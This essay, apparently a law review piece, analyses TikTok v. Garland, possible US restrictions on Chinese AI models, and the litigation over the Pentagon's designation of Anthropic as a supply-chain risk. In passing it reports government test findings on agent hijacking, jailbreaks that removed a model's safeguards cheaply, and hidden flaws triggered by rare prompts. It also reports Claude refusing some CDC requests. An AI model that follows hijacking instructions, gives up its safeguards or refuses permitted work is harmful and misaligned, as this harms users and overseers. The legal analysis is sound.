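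The Harvard Law Review's comment on *TikTok* argues that any genuine content-based purpose should trigger strict scrutiny, and calls the Court's approach a "doctrinal loophole". It notes that in religious freedom cases, the Court has not accepted an innocent justification for a law when officials acted out of hostility to a religion. It also gives the hypothetical example of a future administration closing the message board 4chan, supposedly to fight crime but partly to silence its users.

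The 4chan example shows how hard the loophole would be to use. Much of the illegal activity on a message board consists of what people post, so the government would struggle to describe the crime without referring to content. If it cited data collection instead, it would have to explain why 4chan's data was more dangerous than any other website's. The government could not rely on *TikTok* for that explanation, because 4chan lacks TikTok's exposure to a foreign adversary.

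*First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* uses a better example, President Trump's actions against law firms and universities. It concludes that the government may now be able to use neutral-looking measures against people whose views it dislikes. That would extend *TikTok* considerably. The justices said they declined to question Congress's motives partly because of the large bipartisan vote, and a president who acts alone has no such vote to cite. The same difference matters in the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

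### Did the Court decide too little?

Sharp (2026), in *Judicial Underreach*, criticizes the Court for saying too little about the danger of covert manipulation. She thinks that if the justices had confronted the threat to public debate, they would have seen the need for more demanding review. Because they treated the case as one about data, she argues, a government can now restrict the infrastructure people use to speak and avoid strict scrutiny "simply by invoking ownership or security concerns". She wants courts to distinguish speculative harms from demonstrated threats.

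That distinction would have mattered in *TikTok* because the government had not shown that China had ever taken Americans' data through the app. But a broader opinion probably would not have protected speech better. The D.C. Circuit considered the manipulation rationale and upheld the Act. If the Supreme Court had agreed, it would have given governments its approval for a rationale much closer to censorship. The result in *Smith v. Trump* also suggests that intermediate scrutiny can stop a poorly explained security measure.

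Other commentators emphasize how little the Court decided. Libertarian Guide's *All The Things TikTok v. Garland Did Not Decide*, a reprint of a Reason.com post from the day of the ruling, recommends searching the opinion for hedge words such as "assume" and "need not". Communications of the ACM's *The TikTok Ban and Its Consequences* says the opinion "sidesteps almost all of the major legal issues".

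The decision's effect on speakers depends on how later courts resolve the questions it left open. LPE Project's *The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment* considers it alarming that the Court doubted whether the First Amendment applied at all. It asks readers to imagine the government threatening to close X, Facebook or the New York Times unless the owners sold to someone President Trump approved.

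Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar, opposed the Act. In a comment reprinted as Libertarian Guide's *From Daphne Keller (Stanford) on the Tiktok Case*, she called it a "really stupid" way to protect data. But she had thought TikTok was certain to lose, so she was relieved by the ruling and thought it might be "the best possible outcome".

### How far foreign control limits the ruling

Few commentators defended the result outright, but The Nation (2025) defended the policy behind it, arguing that the United States should keep foreign adversaries from owning "massive communications infrastructure", as it already does with radio and television. This argument supports the Act but not a general power over online speech, because it would not justify forcing the sale of an American company with no ties to an adversary.

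Wang and Lee are less sure that foreign control will remain a firm limit. They trace the deference in *TikTok* to disputes over telecommunications hardware. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to restrict subsidies for equipment from companies it considered security risks. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei objected that the commission lacked expertise in national security, but the court accepted that the commission had drawn on the views of agencies with that expertise. The commission had also filed classified evidence that Huawei could not see.

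Wang and Lee argue that the same deference does more harm when the government restricts a platform. Keeping a Huawei router out of a network does not silence anyone, but the Act threatened millions of cooking tutorials and personal diaries that had no plausible connection to China. They write that earlier content-neutral rules had usually left people other ways to communicate, whereas the Act could remove a whole platform. They warn that officials might eventually make similar claims about YouTube, Meta or X.

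Wang and Lee are right about the cost. But the comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because the Supreme Court relied only on public evidence in *TikTok*. They also accept that the decision is no "general license", since it depended on an identified foreign adversary, overwhelming agreement in Congress and a platform subject to a rival state's laws. A law aimed at an American AI developer would normally involve neither a foreign adversary nor a platform subject to a rival state's laws.

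Adding a data-security rationale would therefore help a legislature less often than the critics fear. It can't save a law that lists forbidden topics, because such a law is content based on its face whatever its purpose. It also doesn't justify singling out one American company whose data practices are like everyone else's. It would help most with a neutrally worded law that covers a whole industry and addresses a real privacy problem. Suppose a state requires every chatbot company to delete users' conversations within a day, and several legislators say they hope the cost will drive a politically biased chatbot out of business. Under the test the Court applied in *TikTok*, the law would probably receive intermediate scrutiny if the record showed that the legislature would have passed it for privacy alone.

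## Chinese chatbots and open-weight models

Congress could most easily apply the reasoning in *TikTok* to Chinese AI. Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are subject to the same laws that could force ByteDance to hand over data, and people tell chatbots things they would not post on social media. But these companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so an American can use a Chinese model without sending its developer any data. A data-security rationale for banning DeepSeek's app may therefore not extend to the model the app uses.

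### Restrictions and proposals

The strictest federal limits so far apply to the government's own computers. In an order dated July 24, 2026, and published in October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can request exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek on some of them.

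DHS used a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Under that law, a council reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation, and then DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

The DeepSeek order does not bind private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence software firms and cloud providers. A company that sells the same program to a federal agency and a bank has a reason to keep DeepSeek out of both versions.

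States acted earlier. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), by February 2025 officials in Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed banning it and other Chinese models from state devices. One state's executive order also bars anyone from using DeepSeek on the state's wireless networks.

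Device bans of this kind raise few First Amendment problems, because a government is choosing its own tools and its employees can still use DeepSeek at home. Several proposals would go further or make the existing limits permanent:

- The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would create a federal list of AI systems from adversary countries and generally bar agencies from using them. Two House committees recommended a similar ban in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not passed the bill.
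- A Senate bill would require agencies to remove the DeepSeek app and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The DHS order already does much of this for civilian agencies.
- Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in July 2026 for broader limits on the use of Chinese models by government contractors, as IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* reports.
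- A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
- Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest bill in January 2025. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which would amount to a general ban. Congress has not passed it.

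The November recommendations come from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They also want an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains.

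The Commerce Department has two powers it could use without a new law. One is the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, is already listed. By June 2026 a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

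The other power comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. In 2024 the department used it to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

A similar ban on a chatbot would be open to challenge because the emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order does not let the President restrict the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. DeepSeek's users could argue that its answers, and perhaps its weights, are informational materials too. The government would reply that it was regulating a service that collects data. Congress can avoid this dispute by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok.

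In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Axios reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models and that some officials had tried to impose de facto bans before (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). In November, American companies were still using Chinese models openly.

### Could the Act reach a chatbot?

The conditions of the Act's general designation process would apply to DeepSeek's chatbot as follows:

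1. People must be able to create an account to "generate, share, and view" text, images or similar content. A chatbot's users generate text, but they may have no way to share it inside the app.
2. The app must have had more than 1,000,000 monthly active users in at least two of the previous three months. A popular chatbot easily meets this condition.
3. At least one user must be able to produce or distribute content that other users can view, and at least one must be able to view what others have produced. A chatbot that keeps every conversation private fails here.
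4. A foreign adversary must control the company. DeepSeek has its headquarters in China, so it qualifies.
5. The President must find that the app presents a significant threat to national security.

The main obstacle is the requirement that users can see each other's content. Many chatbots let a user publish a conversation under a link, and the government could argue that this feature meets the requirement. The company could reply that Congress was describing social media, and that the model wrote most of what a visitor reads. The argument about authorship is weak, since the visitor also sees the user's questions. The argument about social media is better, but the definition does not use that term, so it's hard to predict who would win. An app where people design characters for others to chat with would fit the definition more clearly.

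The Act's general designation process is a poor fit for chatbots if coverage depends on a share button. DeepSeek could remove the button and keep collecting every prompt. A company challenging its designation would ask why, if Congress was concerned about data collection, the Act stops applying once users can't read each other's conversations. The Supreme Court could avoid a similar question in TikTok's case because Congress had designated TikTok by name.

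Unlike DeepSeek, ByteDance is subject to a separate provision of the Act that covers websites and apps it operates, even if users cannot see each other's posts. That wording would cover a ByteDance chatbot. ByteDance could still bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that a chatbot with few American users lacks the scale that helped justify the ban on TikTok.

The Act would not cover a Chinese model that an American company runs for itself. Airbnb, for example, controls its customer-service assistant even though Alibaba trained the underlying model, and a file of weights is not an app with user accounts. Congress would need a new law to restrict such uses, and the justification for that law would depend on where the model runs.

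### One model, three arrangements

Suppose an accounting firm in Ohio wants to use a DeepSeek model to summarize its clients' tax records. The firm could use DeepSeek's own app, pay an American company that hosts the model, or download the weights and run the model on a computer with no internet connection.

If the firm uses DeepSeek's app, its clients' records go to servers in China. The DHS order warns that Chinese law gives cyber and intelligence agencies extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the order also says the app collects personal information when people create accounts and may track their devices. This is essentially the data-collection rationale from *TikTok*. It applies whatever the model answers, because the clients' records would be just as exposed if every summary were perfect.

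In some respects the government would have a stronger case against a Chinese chatbot than it had against TikTok. Users may give a chatbot contracts, medical questions and computer code. If a firm used the app, a warning would not protect the firm's clients, who would never see it. Justice Gorsuch thought a warning on TikTok would likewise fail to protect the people in a user's phone contacts. A ban on the chatbot app would also burden speech less than a ban on TikTok, since the firm could get nearly the same answers from the same model on an American server.

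The Supreme Court relied partly on TikTok having 170 million American users. A company whose chatbot has a small fraction of that number would have a good argument that its case differs from TikTok's. The government would need evidence of how many Americans use the chatbot and what they enter into it.

If an American company hosts the model, the data-collection rationale becomes much weaker. The House committees acknowledged that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the model runs on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models this way. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had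 paid none.

Some risk to data remains. DHS says that DeepSeek's models may contain malware. The House committee behind the Act had a similar worry about TikTok's code, but engineers in China would have kept updating that code. An American host can download the weights once, run them with software it trusts and control what that software connects to. If the model works as an agent with access to email or the web, an attacker might still get it to leak records, so the host has to restrict its access. A government that banned American-hosted models to protect data would have trouble explaining why these precautions were not enough.

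If a firm runs an open-weight model offline, no data reaches China, so the data-collection rationale does not apply. The Chinese military evidently values running models offline too. IANS reports that for one project it wanted four Chinese companies' models on an isolated network with no internet access.

Running a model offline does not remove its hidden flaws. The House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny. If the accounting firm used such a model to write software for its clients, the clients could receive the flawed code. A legislature can try to prevent insecure software for reasons unrelated to anyone's ideas, so it could probably defend a requirement to test models before they write code for a power grid. A complete ban would be harder to defend,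 because it would also stop a student from using the model to practice French.

The offline model may also give slanted answers, such as the Chinese government's position when an employee asks about Taiwan. Officials can't object to that answer without referring to its content, so a law aimed at such answers would probably face strict scrutiny.

The covert-manipulation rationale is also weaker for an open-weight model that a firm has downloaded than it was for TikTok. China could have changed TikTok's recommendations at any time, for example during a crisis over Taiwan, and it could do the same with the answers in DeepSeek's app. But it can't alter the model's file on the firm's computer. Researchers can test that file for bias, and other developers can retrain it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original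 avoided.

A slant can still be covert if people don't know which model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. An AI bill of materials would address that problem without taking the model away from anyone. It would help less with a flaw that appears only in response to rare prompts, which testers may never try.

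### What government tests have found

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

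CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. In a separate test of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

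These findings support different kinds of law:

| Finding | What it could help justify | Does the reason depend on content? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models performed worse on most benchmarks | No security restriction | No |
| Attackers could hijack its agents more easily | Limits on agents that handle sensitive data or systems | No |
| Its safeguards failed against most jailbreaks | Limits on dangerous assistance | Usually yes |
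| Its answers repeated party narratives more often | A law against manipulation | Yes |

CAISI's findings do not support the data-collection rationale because CAISI measured how the models behave, not where users' data goes. DHS cited other evidence about data collection, including DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security firm's analysis of the DeepSeek iPhone app. That evidence concerns DeepSeek's own service and does not help the government restrict a copy of the model in Ohio.

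The hijacking result is the most useful one for a government that wants to avoid strict scrutiny. But any criminal can exploit an easily hijacked agent, so the result does not show a threat specific to China. A law that restricted Chinese agents for this reason but ignored American ones that failed the same test would look underinclusive. A rule requiring every agent to pass the test before handling tax records would be easier to defend.

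Newer models have overtaken the ones in that evaluation. In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model to date in the areas it had tested. V4 Pro scored 32 percent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on a science benchmark, where V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". It later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on a test of developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

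According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found by September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhipu's model initially refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but that testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

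These results show a real danger, but they only weakly support a ban on American use. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, they used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US law that stopped the accounting firm from summarizing tax records would not have hindered the attackers. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, and a foreign criminal has no reason to obey an American ban.

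### Foreign speakers and American readers

DeepSeek probably could not fight a ban by invoking its own right to free speech. American aid groups defeated a rule in 2013 that required funding recipients to oppose prostitution, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to exempt their foreign affiliates, which were legally separate organizations. Chief Judge Srinivasan relied on the 2020 decision when he concluded that ByteDance had no First Amendment rights.

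That emphasis on legal separateness could help a Chinese developer with an American subsidiary, because the subsidiary could claim rights of its own, as TikTok did. The claim would be weaker if the subsidiary only sold access to a model that engineers in China had trained. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett similarly asked whether it would matter if executives abroad made a platform's content decisions and its American employees only carried them out.

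Americans who use Chinese models have a better claim because of *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a case about communist propaganda in the mail. The post office held a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, and would deliver it to Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, only if he returned a postcard. Lamont sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for him without dissent. It reasoned that people would hesitate to tell the government they wanted such material, especially if their jobs depended on official approval.

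Lamont won because the law burdened his own right to receive the magazine, and the Chinese publisher's rights played no part in the decision. An American who wants to read Qwen's answers about Taiwan could make the same argument. Banning an offline model because its answers favor Beijing would burden that right more than the postcard requirement did. A rule that made people register before downloading the model would closely resemble the postcard requirement.

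*Lamont* is much less helpful for challenging a ban on DeepSeek's app, because the app sends every prompt to Beijing, whereas reading a magazine sends nothing back. The government could also argue that Americans would still have access to the model through other companies, though it could not make this argument if it banned the weights too.

*Lamont* does not clearly protect every business use of a Chinese model. When Airbnb has a model summarize support calls, it is using the model as a tool, not seeking foreign ideas. The Third Circuit's view that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code would help the government defend a ban on Chinese models in power plant control systems. The right to receive foreign speech matters most when people ask a model questions and read its answers.

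A disclosure requirement would be easier for the government to defend in court than a ban. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld a law that classified some foreign films as "political propaganda" and required information about their source, partly because people could still show and watch the films. An AI bill of materials could state where a model came from without a loaded term like that.

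### The charge of protectionism

Some critics think officials are repeating the campaign against TikTok. In Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The ‘TikTok Ban’ Will Soon Be Mirrored* (2026), Karl Bode calls that campaign "lazy, corrupt protectionism" and argues that the administration now wants to shield American AI companies from cheaper rivals. He expects a ban on Chinese models to lead to restrictions on open models from other countries. He also doubts that politicians care about privacy, because Congress has never passed a basic internet privacy law.

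After the DHS order became public, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson made a related complaint, objecting to the "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). The Chinese government is not a neutral critic, and it had itself proposed restricting exports of some advanced AI models the week before.

The House report partly supports Bode. One of its five findings is that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and another is that Beijing uses cheap models to make other countries dependent on it. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. A judge could reasonably suspect that some supporters of a ban care more about market share than about spying.

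A protectionist motive would not make a ban content based. Someone who wants to protect OpenAI's revenue doesn't care whether Qwen praises or criticizes the Chinese government. In the *Turner* cases, the Supreme Court accepted fair competition in the television market as an important government interest. The motive would still hurt the government's case, because judges have less reason to defer to a security forecast if most of the evidence behind it is about prices.

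Bode's prediction about other countries' models is less convincing as a matter of law. The data-collection rationale in *TikTok* depended on a foreign adversary's control, so a government that wanted to ban an open model from France would need a different justification.

Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a legitimate concern even without spying, but the evidence for it is mixed. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can also keep running them if China later cuts off access to newer versions. These facts would better support limiting Chinese models in critical systems that are hard to replace than banning them generally.

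The committees also accuse Chinese developers of theft. In September 2026, three US agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models to train their own. The alleged theft could justify penalties against the developers without raising the problem in *Lamont*, because the penalties would not depend on the content of the models' output. But it is a poor reason to stop Americans from using the published weights. Airbnb and DoorDash pay the developers nothing, so banning their use of the weights would take little money from the companies accused of theft.

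## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The 2018 supply-chain law that DHS used to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies also allows action against American companies. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth invoked that law and an older one against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes and had publicly explained why. In August a federal judge in California held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law and found no retaliation.

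### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

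In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He also discussed these risks publicly in a January essay and a February newspaper interview.

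On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media:

- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".
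- Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and he accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling".

The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than Hegseth's post. It kept Anthropic out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems under the older statute. Hegseth made a separate designation under the 2018 law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The company challenged the two designations in different courts.

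### What a retaliation claim requires

In *TikTok*, the justices asked how the Act affected speech and whether the government had a good enough reason for that effect. A retaliation claim depends instead on why officials acted against a particular speaker. The Pentagon may replace one AI supplier with another, which doesn't on its face restrict anyone's speech, but it violates the First Amendment if it drops a supplier to punish criticism.

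Lin applied the test as follows:

1. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech.
2. It had to show that the government's actions would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. It had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in those actions.
4. The government then had to show that it *would* have done the same without any wish to retaliate. Showing that it *could* have done so was not enough.

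The last step resembles the justices' question about Congress's mixed motives in *TikTok*, but there they gave Congress the benefit of the doubt. In a retaliation case, motive is the central issue, and the government bears the burden of proof at this step. The court also does not have to choose a level of scrutiny. Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination might have raised that issue, but Lin did not reach them.

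The government argued that a contract dispute involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had told both the Pentagon and the public what its limits were and why it thought they mattered. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to say no.

A better argument for the government was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin replied that the Pentagon had not treated the two limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. After it did, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one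 reason he thought the risk had become unacceptable.

Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. The government's lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the clause. But Hegseth's ultimatum had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused. What the lawyers wrote months later doesn't show that he would have designated the company even if it had accepted.

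Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, under a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had done much more than end a contract. It had permanently barred Anthropic from every agency and told defense contractors to stop even unrelated business with the company. She added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too.

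### Why Lin did not defer

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she cited *Humanitarian Law Project* for the rule that they must still decide what the First Amendment protects. The record also contained little to defer to, because the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum. Pentagon regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract. Michael's memorandum is dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

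Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not dispute that evidence. Once a Claude model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before installing. In a declaration on March 17, Michael still warned of interference during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

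The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version of its model, since AI models are opaque. An inspector can compare a circuit board with its design, but nobody can read a model's weights and predict everything the model will do. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it will perform, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage. The Pentagon had audited the Claude models it already used and did not claim to have found anything malicious. It also decides when to install a new version.

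The government's most serious argument was about opacity, and better evidence might have made it hard to reject. Lin found that the government had failed to rebut Anthropic's evidence about testing. That finding does not mean that tests can detect every hidden behavior, since they might miss a flaw that appears only after a rare phrase.

But opacity could not justify singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. TikTok's exposure to Chinese control had set it apart from other companies that collect data. The government distinguished Anthropic only by saying that the Pentagon could not trust it, and most of the government's evidence for that was the company's own statements.

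The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and later an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin gave these incidents little weight. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

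The older statute also required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none were available, but the record and his letters to Congress contain no discussion of any. The Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement rules, with the help Amodei had offered. Lin's finding rests on the statute's requirement, so it does not mean that the First Amendment requires the government to choose the mildest measure.

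### Conduct that did not match the fear

The government's behavior made its fear harder to believe. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

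Hegseth's threat is the weakest of these examples, because a government can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. Michael's email is much harder to explain. A promise to allow all lawful uses would not stop a company from sabotaging its own model, so it makes little sense that he was close to signing a contract with a company he suspected of planning to do so.

Lin contrasted the case with *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that an executive order was retaliatory. Talking points released with that order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself did not and had a legitimate national-security basis, so the Ninth Circuit concluded that the President would have issued it anyway. In Anthropic's case, the directives themselves contained hostile language, and Lin found no legitimate security reason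 for such broad measures. Officials could respond by keeping hostile language out of future orders, but they would still need evidence of a security risk.

Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, saw the ruling as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations against companies and attack them on social media. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not explain why a defense contractor should be unable to use Claude for its payroll.

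### The D.C. Circuit reaches the opposite result

In the case under the 2018 law, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case (*Order*, April 8, 2026). They saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. They weighed this against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

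Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but by April Lin had blocked the broadest of them with a preliminary injunction. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and expedited the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The judges heard argument on May 19 and asked for more briefs two days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the Pentagon ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration, and the court combined the company's second petition with its first.

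On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide how to weigh the risk of an AI model that shuts down unexpectedly against the risk of one that picks the wrong targets.

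Katsas pointed out that a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer can't access it afterward. Lin's findings about access do not resolve this problem. The risk of refusal is a sensible reason for an army to reject a product, but it does not show that the developer is a saboteur. Whether the Pentagon needed to show sabotage depended on the wording of each statute.

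The older statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The list in the 2018 law ends with "otherwise manipulate", and the majority held that a person can manipulate a thing by operating or controlling it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the word more narrowly in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" to cover only hostile, deceptive acts.

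Henderson's reading is better because nearly every software company decides in advance what its product will refuse to do, and Congress probably did not intend a law about sabotage to cover them all. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

### Two inferences from the same history

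The D.C. Circuit majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company. But it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by offering it more work. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's insults but thought Hegseth's post was mainly about the contract term Anthropic had refused.

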